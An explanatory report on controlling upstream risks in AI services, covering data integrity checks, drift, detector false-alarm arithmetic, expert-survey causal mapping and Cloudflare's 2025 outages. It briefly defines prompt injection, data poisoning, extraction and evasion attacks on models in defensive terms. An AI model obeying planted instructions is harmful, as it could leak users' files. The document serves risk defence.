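# Controls on the upstream risks of deployed AI services: data integrity, algorithmic stability and security

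## Driving risks and how controls on them are judged

An AI service consists of a trained model, the data it learned from, the software and machines that run it, the live data it reads, and the people or programs that act on its answers. Lenders use such services to score loan applications, and hospitals use them to identify patients at risk. When a service fails, the harm tends to appear at the end of the process, as a wrong decision or a loss of users' trust, but the cause can lie several steps earlier.

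A driving risk tends to cause other risks in the same service, while a dependent risk mostly results from others. In *Evaluating AI adoption challenges in healthcare using a Multi-Criteria Decision-Making approach*, Venugopal, Garg and colleagues (2026) used expert opinion to sort fifteen obstacles to the use of AI in healthcare this way, with data quality among the causes and patient trust among the effects. The experts were judging barriers to adoption, not faults recorded in live services. Bad data, shifts in a model's behaviour and deliberate tampering are driving risks that an operator can act on directly, through controls on data integrity, algorithmic stability and security respectively.

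### One request through a service

A lender might use a model trained on old loans to score each application from 0 to 100, and refuse anyone below 60. The first place a fault can enter is the training data, long before anyone applies for a loan. If clerks mislabelled some defaults, the records left out a whole class of borrower, or somebody planted false examples (data poisoning), the model learned the error.

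Training produces a model file, which is mostly a large set of numbers called weights. Staff copy the file, package it and often download it from someone else's site. At any of these steps, an intruder could alter the weights or hide code that runs when a server loads the file.

Serving software loads the file, converts the application into the numbers the model takes as input and runs the calculation. The hardware it runs on has its own drivers and firmware. A new version of any of these can change the score even if the model is unchanged.

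The form and a record that the lender fetches from a credit bureau arrive at the same moment as live data. *AI Data Security* (2025), an information sheet from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies, gives an example of a fault at this point, in which an upstream field changes from miles to kilometres and the model goes on calculating as before. If the model reads free text, the live data may also contain a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions from an attacker that the model follows against its user's interest.

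The last risks arise in the output and how the lender uses it. Harm can occur when the software compares a correct score with the wrong threshold, or when nobody checks a wrong score. ANSSI's *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency and its partners, warns that poorly trained staff rely too much on automation and fail to notice when a system behaves oddly.

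Security agencies divide the path a little differently. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, which New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) issued in March 2026 with agencies in seven other countries, lists data, models, software, hardware and third-party services. An outside company may run any or all stages of the path, so third-party services are not really a separate stage. The company's faults then come with the service it provides.

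Suppose the credit bureau's import program drops a decimal point, so that a debt of £2,000.00 becomes £200,000. The applicant's score falls from 71 to 38 and the lender refuses her. The corrupted record is the driving risk, because the wrong score depends on it and the refusal depends on the score. An appeals desk would help this applicant but not the next thousand people whose records pass through the same import.

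Real chains branch, and they can also loop. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes causal maps, which are diagrams of events connected by arrows. On such a map, the import fault would have many outgoing arrows. *RCModel, a Risk Chain Model for Risk Reduction in AI Services* (2020) draws its example chain from the AI system through the provider to the user, but allows for lines that run both ways or start elsewhere. The lender's chain could well loop, because the people the lender refuses leave no repayment record for the next model to train on.

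### Integrity, stability and security

Data integrity means that data are complete, correct and unaltered except by authorised changes, from collection to use. NSA uses a similar definition from the US intelligence community's lexicon, under which data in transit must have "verifiably not been changed unexpectedly".

Data quality is broader than data integrity. The lender might hold a complete and correct archive of loans made in one city between 2015 and 2019. The archive would rightly pass an integrity check, but it would still be a poor guide to applicants elsewhere today.

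Integrity checks also cover less than their name suggests. The standard tool is the hash, a short code that a program computes from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. NCSC-NZ points out that a matching hash proves only that the copy equals what the source published. If the bureau dropped the decimal point before publishing the record, every hash downstream will still match.

Algorithmic stability, in the operational sense, means that a deployed model keeps performing as tested when inputs, hardware, software or versions change. Drift and regression can both undermine it. Drift is a change over time in the live data or in how they relate to correct answers, and regression occurs when an update makes the service worse.

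Learning theorists use the same phrase for something else. They train a model on a data set S, replace one example to get S′, train again, and ask how far apart the two models' losses can be on any single case z. If

|loss(A(S), z) − loss(A(S′), z)| ≤ β

for every such pair of data sets and every z, the training method A has uniform stability β. The expected gap between its error on the training data and its error on fresh data from the same source is then at most β. This is a useful guarantee, but a guarantee about training. Suppose the lender's new serving software cuts the last digit off every income. The training method can have as small a β as anyone likes and the scores will still be wrong, because the model no longer receives data like those it learned from.

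Security controls address attackers who want to make the service misbehave or to extract confidential information from it. ANSSI sorts attacks specific to AI into poisoning, extraction (recovering training data or model parameters) and evasion (altering an input so the system mishandles it). It also considers an ordinary break-in at the hosting infrastructure a plausible and critical route of attack.

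These categories overlap, since a poisoned record is a failure of both security and integrity, and symptoms alone do not show which category a problem belongs to. The speed of a change offers a reasonable first guess, but no more. NSA suggests that a slow decline points to drift and an abrupt, dramatic change to an attacker. However, the agency's own example of miles turning into kilometres is an abrupt change without an attack, and a patient attacker could also cause a slow decline.

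### Preventing, detecting, recovering

Each kind of control can act before a fault enters, while it is doing damage, or afterwards.

| | Prevent | Detect | Recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data integrity | Limit who may change records; require a signature on each revision | Compare hashes; test units, ranges and missing fields | Restore the last verified copy |
| Algorithmic stability | Test every new version before release | Compare live results with a trusted reference set | Return to the earlier version (rollback) |
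| Security | Use model formats that cannot execute code | Scan files; monitor inputs and outputs | Isolate the service and rebuild it from clean parts |

A detector becomes a preventive control if it can stop the process it monitors. For example, a hash check that stops a training run when it finds a mismatch prevents a bad model. If the check only logs the mismatch for weekly review, staff can use the log to explain a bad model after it has been trained.

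NCSC-NZ holds that preventing data problems often works better than detecting them. It gives no figures, but the claim is reasonable because data sets are huge and poisoned examples are hard to find in them, especially when the source was already compromised. Repair is also hard. One remedy for poisoning is to outnumber the bad examples with good ones, but NSA notes that this works only during training. A finished model has to be retrained or replaced.

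The agencies' guidance devotes much less space to recovery than to the other two. ANSSI recommends a degraded mode in which the organisation carries on without the AI system, and warns that long dependence can leave nobody able to do the work by hand. For the lender, a degraded mode might be a few loan officers assessing applications with a rulebook. Rollback restores the model but doesn't change its past refusals, so someone would also have to score the refused customers again.

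### The measures, and a worked example

*A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) gives the usual definitions of the two basic measures. The detection rate is the probability of an alarm given a real attack or fault, and the false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm given that nothing is wrong. Neither gives the probability that a particular alarm is real, which is what the person answering it wants to know.

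If 1 batch of data in 200 is bad, a check that catches 95% of bad batches and flags 2% of good ones will raise mostly false alarms. In 10,000 batches, it will on average catch 47.5 of the 50 bad ones and flag 199 of the 9,950 good ones, so about four in five of its roughly 247 alarms will be false.

In general, if p is the share of bad batches, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

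pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

When p is small, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on f. A perfect detection rate would raise that share only from 19% to 20%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to about 70%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate is what limits software that watches networks for break-ins. The fallacy in his title is forgetting how rare an event is when reading a positive result. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) gives the same warning for machine-learning detectors of any rare event.

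False alarms can far exceed what analysts can review. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, considers an organisation that receives 2.5 terabytes of traffic a day, a figure from 2011, and a detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets. The detector would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst handled twelve alerts an hour, the organisation would need nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. Judging traffic packet by packet is a harsh assumption, and Erbacher grants that the problem is smaller for whole sessions. But his argument depends on the order of magnitude, which would hold even after considerable adjustments to the figures.

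Published rates also need checking because researchers define the terms differently. Erbacher collected papers that define "false alarm rate" in at least five ways, some of which count missed attacks, and found one paper that compared figures across studies without noticing that the formulas differed. Under the definitions he found, the batch check's "false alarm rate" could be 2%, 3.5%, 5%, 7% or 81%. Accuracy can also mislead, because a broken check that never raises an alarm is right about 99.5% of the batches, while the batch check is right about 98%.

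A low attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve their aim under stated test conditions, is hard to interpret unless one knows how many attempts the service allows. If 1% of attempts succeed and an attacker can make a hundred independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

The speed of detection and recovery matters as much as any of these rates. Time to detection runs from when a fault enters to the first alarm that someone acts on, and time to recovery runs from that alarm until the service gives sound answers again. If the lender scores 500 applications an hour and takes six hours to notice the decimal point and two to fix it, the fault will have been present for 4,000 applications. A weekly check that catches nearly every fault can easily do worse than a mediocre hourly one.

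Detectors are also judged on cost, which *A Survey on Security Metrics* divides into the expense of running the detector and the damage from what it misses. If each alarm takes twenty minutes to examine, the 247 alarms take about 82 hours, or an hour and three quarters for every bad batch found. Whether that work is worthwhile depends on what a bad batch does downstream.

### Why a laboratory result may not carry over

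Test sets contain far too many attacks. Erbacher cites one in which attacks made up 40% of the data. If the batch check is run on 10,000 batches and 40% are bad, it raises 3,920 alarms, 97% of which are real. In a live service where 1 batch in 200 is bad, only 19% of its alarms are real, even though its detection and false-alarm rates are the same.

Those rates also change in practice, because live data contain oddities missing from the test set and attackers change their methods once they meet a control. A laboratory attack success rate reflects only the attacks that the testers thought to try. NCSC-NZ notes that comparing data with a reference set is worthless if someone has poisoned the reference set as well. It also concedes that the effectiveness of the security tools now on sale can be hard to verify, and advises buyers to do their own testing.

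In a live service, the false-alarm rate is easy enough to estimate because staff examine the alarms, but the miss rate is hard to estimate because misses raise no alarm. In the worked example, two or three of the some 9,750 batches that pass the check are bad, so an auditor would have to inspect about 3,900 passed batches by hand to expect to find one. An operator can plant bad batches and count how many the check catches, but this tests only for faults that somebody thought of.

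### Risks that come with the model and risks of use

Most organisations buy their models, which limits the controls they can apply. *Mapping the Generative AI Risk Space*, a briefing from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (Van der Meulen, Lefebvre and Wixom, 2026), separates embedded risks from enacted ones. Embedded risks come with the purchased model, through the quality of its training data, its habits of behaviour and the changes made by the vendor's updates. Enacted risks come from the buyer's own choices, such as how to write the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every request), what data staff may enter, what permissions to grant, and whether anyone checks an answer before acting on it.

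A buyer cannot clean training data that it never sees, but it can choose the vendor carefully, run its own evaluations and require the vendor by contract to announce changes. The buyer can control enacted risks directly. One executive whom the researchers interviewed, for example, described a rule that bars staff from using the tool if they lack the expertise to challenge its output.

The evidence here is 62 interviews with data and technology executives from 41 organisations, all of them on the research centre's own advisory board. The interviews are good evidence of what such executives worry about, but they cannot show how often each kind of risk leads to a failure or which remedies work.

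The two are also harder to separate during an attack. The tendency to follow instructions hidden in a document comes with the model, but whether it leads to a silly summary or a leak of customer files depends on what the buyer has allowed the model to read and send.

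## How expert surveys decide which risks drive others

Venugopal and colleagues asked fifteen experts to score how strongly each barrier influences every other one, then used the scores to calculate which barriers are causes and which are effects. Their method is DEMATEL (Decision-Making Trial and Evaluation Laboratory). *Understanding security challenges in the software supply chain through causal relationships*, which applies the method to software, credits Fontela and Gabus with developing it in 1974. Management researchers use it widely, and *DEMATEL Technique* (Si, You and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 346 papers on it from 2006 to 2016. The reliability of a "driving risk" label in such a study depends on both the experts' scores and the calculation.

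### The calculation

Suppose the lender asks its staff about three risks: data faults, unstable outputs and harm to users. Each person fills in a grid, scoring how strongly each risk influences each of the others on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (very high). Averaging the grids gives a matrix A, in which each row holds one risk's influence on the others.

| Influence of … on … | Data faults | Unstable outputs | User harm |
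|---|---|---|---|
| Data faults | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Unstable outputs | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| User harm | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The next step is to divide every score by the largest row total, which is 5 here. In the resulting matrix N, data faults have a direct influence of 0.6 on unstable outputs and 0.4 on user harm.

Data faults can also harm users indirectly, by making outputs unstable. DEMATEL values a chain at the product of its links, so this one counts for 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Squaring N gives the totals for all two-step chains, cubing it gives the three-step chains, and so on. The total-relation matrix T adds up chains of every length:

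T = N + N² + N³ + … = N(I − N)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The idea comes from Leontief's input-output economics, which traces demand for one product back through all the industries that supply it. Dividing by 5 makes long chains count for less, so that the sum stays finite. That is a mathematical convenience. Nobody has measured how fast influence fades along a chain.

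| T | Data faults | Unstable outputs | User harm | Row total (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data faults | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.02 | 2.12 |
| Unstable outputs | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.91 | 1.53 |
| User harm | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| Column total (R) | 0.51 | 1.53 | 2.12 | |

Including indirect effects raises the influence of data faults on user harm from 0.40 to 1.02, so more than half of it is indirect. These numbers are not probabilities, since they can exceed 1.

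A risk's row total D is the influence it gives, and its column total R is the influence it receives. A risk counts as driving if D − R is positive and as dependent if it is negative. Here D − R is +1.61 for data faults, 0 for unstable outputs and −1.61 for user harm. Researchers also report D + R, which they call prominence, as a measure of how involved a risk is in the whole system. Unstable outputs have the highest prominence, at 3.05, while data faults and user harm each have 2.62.

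The zero in the bottom left corner of A leaves out the loop in the lender's chain, from refused applicants back to the training data. If the staff remember the loop and raise that one score, the results change:

| Score for user harm → data faults | Data faults | Unstable outputs | User harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.61 | 0 | −1.61 |
| 3 | +0.83 | 0 | −0.83 |
| 4 | −0.59 | 0 | +0.59 |

When the score is 3, data faults are still the driver, but only about half as strong a one. When it is 4, the labels swap, and the lender would conclude that user harm drives its data faults. The other five scores are the same in all three rows.

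### Counting links instead of weighing them

In interpretive structural modelling (ISM), experts answer a simpler yes-or-no question: does one risk lead to another? If A leads to B and B leads to C, the analyst adds a link from A to C. A risk's driving power is the number of risks it leads to, counting itself, and its dependence is the number that lead to it. MICMAC, a French technique that usually accompanies ISM, plots the two counts against each other. Risks with high driving power and low dependence are the drivers. Those that score high on both are "linkage" risks, which affect other risks and are affected by them.

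If the lender counts a score of 2 or more as a yes, data faults have a driving power of 3, unstable outputs 2 and user harm 1. If it also counts a score of 1 as a yes, every risk reaches every other and all three have a driving power of 3, so the lender can't tell which risk drives the others.

*Blockchain Technology Adoption in Food Bank Supply Chains* (2025) argues for DEMATEL over ISM on the ground that ISM cannot account for the overall influence of each barrier. *Analysis of Internet of Things Implementation Barriers in the Cold Supply Chain* (2024) and *Study on the Identification of Financial Risk Path Under the Digital Transformation* (2023) each combine DEMATEL with ISM and MICMAC. Agreement between the methods is a weak check if the same experts supply the answers for both.

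### Three surveys of AI risks

Venugopal and colleagues surveyed five healthcare practitioners, six AI researchers and data scientists, and four policy experts. Each judged the 210 possible influences among fifteen barriers. Data privacy was the strongest driver (+0.94), followed by data quality (+0.87) and a lack of AI governance (+0.65). Patient trust was the most dependent (−0.48). Each score is the influence a barrier gives minus the influence it receives. Data quality gives 3.79 units and receives 2.92, so even a leading driver is heavily influenced by other barriers.

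The same experts also ranked the barriers by importance, using a separate method based on pairwise comparisons, and the result differs from the ranking by how strongly each barrier drives the others. Poor interoperability between computer systems is the fourth-strongest driver but ranks thirteenth of fifteen in importance. Explainability ranks fourth in importance even though it is a dependent risk.

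The DEMATEL results also contain a mistake. Total influence given equals total influence received, so the D − R values must add up to zero. The published values add up to +0.89, and rounding fifteen figures to two decimals could explain at most 0.08 of that. The paper gives only D + R and D − R, so a reader cannot tell which figures are wrong. Correcting the mistake may well leave the ranking unchanged, but the top two barriers, at +0.94 and +0.87, are too close to say with confidence which comes first.

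Gedikli (2025), in *Challenges for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Services*, asked five people in Türkiye (three academics in health management, a nurse who lectures and a physician) to score how ten risks influence one another. He published the full matrices, and his D − R values do add up to zero. Data quality is the top driver at +1.46. Safety and security score +0.81, just behind algorithmic bias, and inconsistent performance by an AI system, which he calls verifiability risk, scores +0.40. So versions of all three risks in this report come out as drivers. Mistrust among patients, staff and the public is the most dependent risk at −1.44. The average score for the influence of security on mistrust is exactly 4, the maximum, so all five people must have given it that score.

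Data privacy ranked first in the other healthcare survey but is the weakest of Gedikli's six drivers, at +0.19. Gedikli's panel had only five people, none of them an AI specialist. The definitions are also a problem, because the paper describes algorithmic bias and integration challenges in almost the same words, as a mixture of data ownership, data sharing, liability and system failure. Yet bias scores +0.83 and integration −0.80. If the survey forms used the same wording, the participants must have judged the two risks by their labels.

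Jonnala, Thomas and Mishra (2025), in *Navigating ethical minefields*, surveyed 15 developers, 15 end users and 15 policymakers about 14 risks of generative AI. They used "grey" DEMATEL, which treats each verbal rating as a range of values and then reduces the range to a single number. According to their text, developers saw toxic output as the most influential risk, with strong effects on improper usage and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact).

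The developers' own matrix does not support describing toxic output as a major driver of other risks. Its row total, which measures its influence on the others, ranks seventh of fourteen, and its net value is only +0.06. Its influence on hallucination is 0.07, the smallest figure in its row. The description fits the end users' matrix better, where toxic output has the largest row total and a net value of +0.70. *Integrating AI in social engineering* (Păvăloaia, Georgescu and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless repeats that developers identified toxic output as a major driver, and includes the link to hallucinations.

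The surveys agree less than their summaries suggest. The table gives D − R for the risks most relevant to this report. The figures for Jonnala and colleagues come from summing the rows and columns of their published matrices. Only the signs can be compared across studies, because the size of D − R depends on the number of risks and on the scaling.

| | Venugopal and colleagues | Gedikli | Jonnala and colleagues: developers | End users | Policymakers |
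|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality, or data bias | +0.87 | +1.46 | −0.19 | −0.35 | −0.08 |
| Security | not listed | +0.81 | −0.33 | −1.50 | −1.50 |
| Trust, or mistrust | −0.48 | −1.44 | not listed | not listed | not listed |

In the generative AI survey, all three groups' scores made software security the risk most dependent on the others. This is very hard to believe, because the questionnaire's own example of a security issue was a development platform open to code injection that could alter a model's behaviour, which is plainly a cause. The questionnaire also defined output bias as a result of bias in the data or the model, yet in all three matrices output bias influences data bias more than the reverse. End users gave toxic output a total influence of 0.25 on software security, against 0.04 in the opposite direction. Some feedback from outputs to data is real, but offensive text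 does not create software vulnerabilities. Somebody may have swapped the rows and columns, or the respondents may have scored how much each risk worried them, but the paper doesn't include enough information to tell.

### Why influence scores are not causal evidence

A score of 3 means that experts believe one risk strongly influences another. That belief may come from years of handling incidents or from often hearing "garbage in, garbage out", and the score is the same either way. Surveying more experts would average out individual quirks but not a mistake they share. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) consulted 272 experts over several rounds, far more than the fifteen-person panels. Their answers are still opinions, though, and they concern how severe each risk is and who is vulnerable to it rather than which risks cause others.

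A robustness test does not fix this either. Venugopal and colleagues changed their scores slightly and found that the main drivers stayed in the causal group. The test is useful for showing that small changes in the scores do not alter this result. However, it starts from the panel's scores every time, so it cannot detect that the panel misjudged a link or forgot one, as the lender's staff did.

DEMATEL's arithmetic also assumes that influence passes along chains. Experts could truthfully say that data faults cause unstable outputs and that unstable outputs cause harm, but "unstable outputs" may mean something different in each statement. Missing postcodes might shift the lender's scores by a point or two, while the harm to applicants comes from thirty-point swings after a bad software update. DEMATEL would then wrongly attribute some of that harm to data faults.

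The results also depend on which risks are on the list. If the lender removes user harm from its original grid and recalculates without changing the remaining scores, unstable outputs go from 0 to −1 and become a dependent risk. If it removes data faults instead, unstable outputs go to +1 and become a driver. In the real surveys, a risk that the researchers left out could not come out as a driver. Jonnala and colleagues acknowledge that data poisoning was missing from their framework.

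Even a correct causal map would not show which control to buy. Suppose the lender makes 100 wrong refusals a month, 70 because of data faults and 20 because of bad updates. If the only data check it can afford catches one fault in ten, the check prevents 7 wrong refusals. If testing updates before release catches four bad ones in five, it prevents 16. The lender should therefore start by testing updates, even though data faults cause more of the wrong refusals. To choose well, it needs to know how effective each control is, which none of the three surveys covered.

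The lender could get direct evidence by running the new data check on a random half of its applications and comparing the rate of wrong refusals with the other half. None of the three surveys included such a test. Venugopal and colleagues write that tackling the strongest drivers is "likely to generate cascading improvements", which is a reasonable guess rather than a finding. They also call for validating the causal relationships against real-world outcomes. Jonnala and colleagues acknowledge that they did not quantify or simulate cascading effects.

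### The case for asking experts anyway

An operator launching a new service has no incidents to count but still has to decide what to check first. A survey costs less than waiting for failures. Unlike a simple list of risks, it also makes people say which risk drives the other in each link. When an engineer gives a link 0 and a loan officer gives it 4, the disagreement is worth discussing, because one of them may know about a failure the other has never seen. Averaging the two scores puts a 2 in the matrix and hides the disagreement, so the individual grids are worth keeping.

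The two healthcare panels also agreed that data quality is a strong driver and trust a dependent risk, despite working from different lists. Their agreement adds a little support, but less than two independent measurements would, because the researchers drew both lists from published literature that the experts had probably read too. The better reason to believe that bad data cause wrong answers is that people can trace the mechanism step by step, as with the misplaced decimal point in the credit record.

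An operator can treat the matrix as a list of hypotheses and test many of them without waiting for an accident. For example, it can feed corrupted records to a copy of the service and count how many decisions change. A link that experts scored at 4 may turn out to have no effect because the software already rejects such records.

The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), guidance for public bodies published on 8 September, acknowledges that there is little historical data for estimating how likely AI risks are. It lists expert judgement as one way to fill the gap, along with analysis of existing records, model tests, and experiments and monitoring during trials. Teams score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiply the two. Because each risk is scored separately, an upstream fault can get a low score if the team considers only its immediate effect.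 For example, a seemingly minor data error rated 4 for likelihood and 2 for impact would score 8, below a wrong refusal rated 3 and 4, which would score 12, even if the data error causes most of the wrong refusals.

Causal mapping could correct for that, but it has only a small role in the guidance. A central team at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology is mainly responsible for it, and is preparing common risk scenarios and mapping their causes so that project teams can treat causes and not just symptoms. The Government Digital Service encourages departments to keep and share a log of their AI risks, partly to show where investment in causal mapping would help most. The maps are used to find treatments, which is a more modest aim than ranking every risk by its influence. A log of anticipated risks alone would record only opinion, as a survey does, so the logs will be much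 more valuable for finding treatments if departments also record what went wrong, what caused it and whether the treatment worked.

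## Data checks: the Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network between websites and their visitors that speeds up pages and blocks attacks. On 18 November 2025, a faulty data file for a machine-learning model stopped most of the network's traffic for about three hours. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, called it the company's worst outage since 2019. He is Cloudflare's chief executive, so this is the company's own account, but it is detailed and unflattering.

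### From a permissions change to error pages

The model estimates how likely a request is to come from a program rather than a person. Website owners use its output, the bot score, to decide which requests to block. A file lists the features, or individual traits of a request, that the model should use. Every five minutes a program rebuilt this file and sent it to all of Cloudflare's servers so the model could keep up with new kinds of bot.

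To build the list, the program queried a database for the columns of a particular table. The database held two sets of entries for that table, one in a section named "default" and the other in an underlying section named "r0". The query didn't specify a section, but this had never mattered because the program's account had access to only the first set. At 11:05 UTC, as part of a security improvement, engineers changed the permissions to make the second set visible too. Everything the database returned afterwards was accurate, but the query now returned both sets, so the file filled up with duplicates.

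The software on each server had reserved memory for at most 200 features, well above the 60 or so that the model used. Prince writes that the file doubled in size and that it contained more than 200 features. Doubling 60 gives only 120, so the number of rows must have more than tripled, and he doesn't explain how.

Cloudflare was replacing its proxy, the program that passes traffic between visitors and websites, and the two versions failed differently. The newer proxy crashed when the file exceeded the limit, and visitors saw error pages. The older one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who had set rules to block bots therefore blocked many real people.

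### Three minutes to notice, three hours to fix

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | The first errors appear in customers' traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects a problem |
| 11:35 | Staff open an incident call |
| 13:05 | Two affected services switch to an older proxy, which reduces the harm |
| 13:37 | Engineers, now confident that the feature file is the trigger, work on restoring an earlier version |
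| 14:24 | They stop new files from going out and finish testing an old one |
| 14:30 | The old file reaches the whole network and most services recover |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

Cloudflare's accounts differ on when the outage started and how long it lasted. Prince's text gives the start as 11:20, and his timeline gives it as 11:28. By the timeline, the main failure lasted just over three hours, but the company's later recovery plan gives a duration of about two hours and ten minutes.

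At first the network kept failing and recovering because engineers were gradually applying the permissions change to the many machines that run the database. The five-minute job produced a bad file when it ran on a machine with the change, and a good file otherwise. A bad file made the network fail, and the next good file restored it. Once every machine had the change, all the files were bad and the failure became constant.

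Internal faults rarely come and go like this, so the engineers suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, also went down by coincidence. The NSA's rule of thumb that an abrupt change suggests an attacker would have led them to the same mistaken suspicion.

Engineers detected the problem quickly but took another two hours to diagnose it. The alarms came from downstream symptoms, such as error pages and failures in a storage service, which could have had dozens of causes. An alarm reporting duplicate rows in the feature file would have shown the engineers where to look. Data checks can therefore speed up diagnosis, a benefit that a detection rate doesn't measure.

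### Which checks would have caught the file

A data check is a rule that a program applies to a batch of data before anything else uses it. *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification* (Schelter, Lange and colleagues, 2018) describes Deequ, an Amazon tool that lets engineers write "unit tests" for data, like the small tests programmers write for code. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019), from Google, argues that the data used to train and run a model deserve as much care as the algorithm. The table applies the main types of check to Cloudflare's file.

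| Check | What it tests | Result for the November file |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | Does each entry have the expected fields and data types? | Probably passes, since each duplicate looks like a valid entry |
| Uniqueness | Does any entry appear twice? | Fails |
| Completeness | Is anything missing? | Passes |
| Range | Are values and counts within set limits? | Fails if the rule limits the number of features |
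| Freshness | Are the data recent enough? | Passes, since the file was minutes old |
| Comparison with earlier batches | Are the size and statistics close to recent ones? | Fails |
| Comparison of training with live data | Does the model receive the same features, in the same form, as in training? | Fails |

A uniqueness check would have been the best of these, because it needs no threshold and would have caught the first bad file. It would also have caught a smaller fault, such as ten duplicated features, which would otherwise have stayed under the limit of 200 and reached the model unnoticed.

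Comparing a batch with earlier ones needs more care. An example check in the Deequ paper raises a warning when a batch's size is more than three standard deviations from the mean of previous batches, and an error at more than four. If the feature file had contained exactly 60 rows for weeks, the standard deviation would be zero, and the check would raise an error if someone deliberately added a feature. A growth limit of, for example, 20% would allow small additions and still stop a file that had doubled in size.

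Cloudflare already had a range check, the limit of 200 features, and each server correctly detected that the file exceeded it. However, the servers ran the check only after the file had reached the whole network, and the newer proxy's code crashed when the check failed, which was the immediate cause of the outage. If the program that builds the file had applied the same limit before sending it out, the servers would have kept using the previous version.

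To pick the right rule before November, someone would have had to imagine that an accurate answer from the company's own database could be harmful. Prince's first remedy is to check files that Cloudflare generates as carefully as files from users. This is a sensible general rule because it doesn't require guessing which assumption will fail.

### Releasing data in stages

In a staged release, an operator sends a change to a small share of its servers and watches the results before extending it to the rest. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the recovery plan published on 19 December, explains that the company already released software this way. New versions went first to employees' traffic, then to free customers, then to growing shares of everyone else, and the system automatically reversed a release if something looked wrong. Configuration, including the feature file, skipped these steps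 and reached the network within seconds.

New files went out quickly because attackers change their methods quickly and the model has to be kept current. But a short trial would have added little delay. If each new file went to 1% of servers for one minute first, the other 99% would get it a minute late, and a file that crashed the proxy would interrupt about 1% of traffic for about a minute.

The trial only works if somebody monitors a quantity that the fault would change. A count of error pages would have revealed the crashes on the newer proxy. The older proxy produced no errors, so its count would have looked normal while every request scored zero. To catch that fault, the operator would also have had to monitor the scores.

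A last-known-good copy is the most recent version that worked. Cloudflare's engineers used one to end the outage, restoring service six minutes after they stopped the new files. Servers can do the same automatically by keeping the previous file until the new one has passed its checks. The copy gets older in the meantime, so a freshness check should alert staff when it has been in use for too long. Bot detection can probably use an hour-old list of features, and the lender in the earlier examples could use a day-old copy of a credit record but not a year-old one.

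If there is no good copy, the operator has to either stop (fail closed) or continue without the data (fail open). Cloudflare concluded that it should have let traffic through with a default classification, even though this would have weakened bot detection for a while. For a website that sells shoes, this is better than going offline. A login system should normally fail closed, because otherwise an attacker who can break the check could get in. The lender should also stop scoring and pass the application to a loan officer, since a score calculated from a corrupt record may be worse than a day's delay.

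The older proxy kept running without a bot score and returned zero instead, which customers' rules treated as a sign of a bot. A separate value for "unknown" would have let each customer decide what to do.

### The December outage and the repairs

On 5 December, seventeen days after the first outage, part of the network failed again. Cloudflare (2025) reported that the failure affected customers accounting for about 28% of its web traffic and lasted about 25 minutes. Engineers were protecting customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. To inspect requests for the flaw, the servers had to hold more of each request in memory, so the engineers raised the limit from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte. They released this change gradually, but when they found that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, they turned the tool off using the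 system that sends settings to every server within seconds.

Turning it off exposed a bug that had been in the older proxy for years. The engineers had used a killswitch, which quickly disables a troublesome rule, on a type of rule that nobody had used it on before. The proxy skipped the rule as intended, then looked for the rule's results, found none and returned an error. The newer proxy, which had crashed in November, didn't have this bug. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still defends killswitches, arguing that systems will always surprise their operators, who then need ways to change a system's behaviour while it runs.

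In both outages, a change that nobody had tried on a small share of traffic reached the whole network in seconds. Cloudflare acknowledged this, and said that the fixes it planned after the November outage would have helped in December but weren't finished. The faults differed, and no check on the feature file could have prevented the December outage, because the setting was valid and the bug was in the code that read it. Staged release could have limited both outages without anyone foreseeing either fault, which is a strong argument for putting it ahead of any single data check.

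Recovery was also much faster in December. The engineers had probably just made the change by hand and could connect it with the errors, whereas the November file came from an automatic job that depended on someone else's change to a database.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), published on 1 May, announced the end of the repair work. A new system called Snapstone now releases most internal configuration changes in stages, monitors their effects and automatically reverses those that cause problems. It can handle data files like the one in November and settings like the one in December. If a server can't read new bot-detection data, it keeps using the old data, or lets traffic through if it has none. Cloudflare also banned the coding shortcut that crashed the newer proxy, and uses AI code reviewers to enforce the ban. In April, more than 200 staff practised emergency access to internal tools,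 because the company's own security systems had kept engineers from tools they needed during both outages.

Cloudflare says this work would have prevented both global outages. The claim is believable for the November file, because either the trial on a small share of traffic or the fallback copy should have been enough. But this is the company's own judgement, and most of the evidence for it will come from how the network handles the next bad file.

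### How well automated checks work in production

Few companies publish how often their data checks catch real faults. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) gives an account from Meta, where models retrain automatically on new data every few hours or days. If a bug in an app corrupts the audio data, for example, the model learns from the corrupted records and keeps making worse predictions after someone has fixed the app. The usual test before releasing a new model may not catch this, because the test examples come from the same corrupted data.

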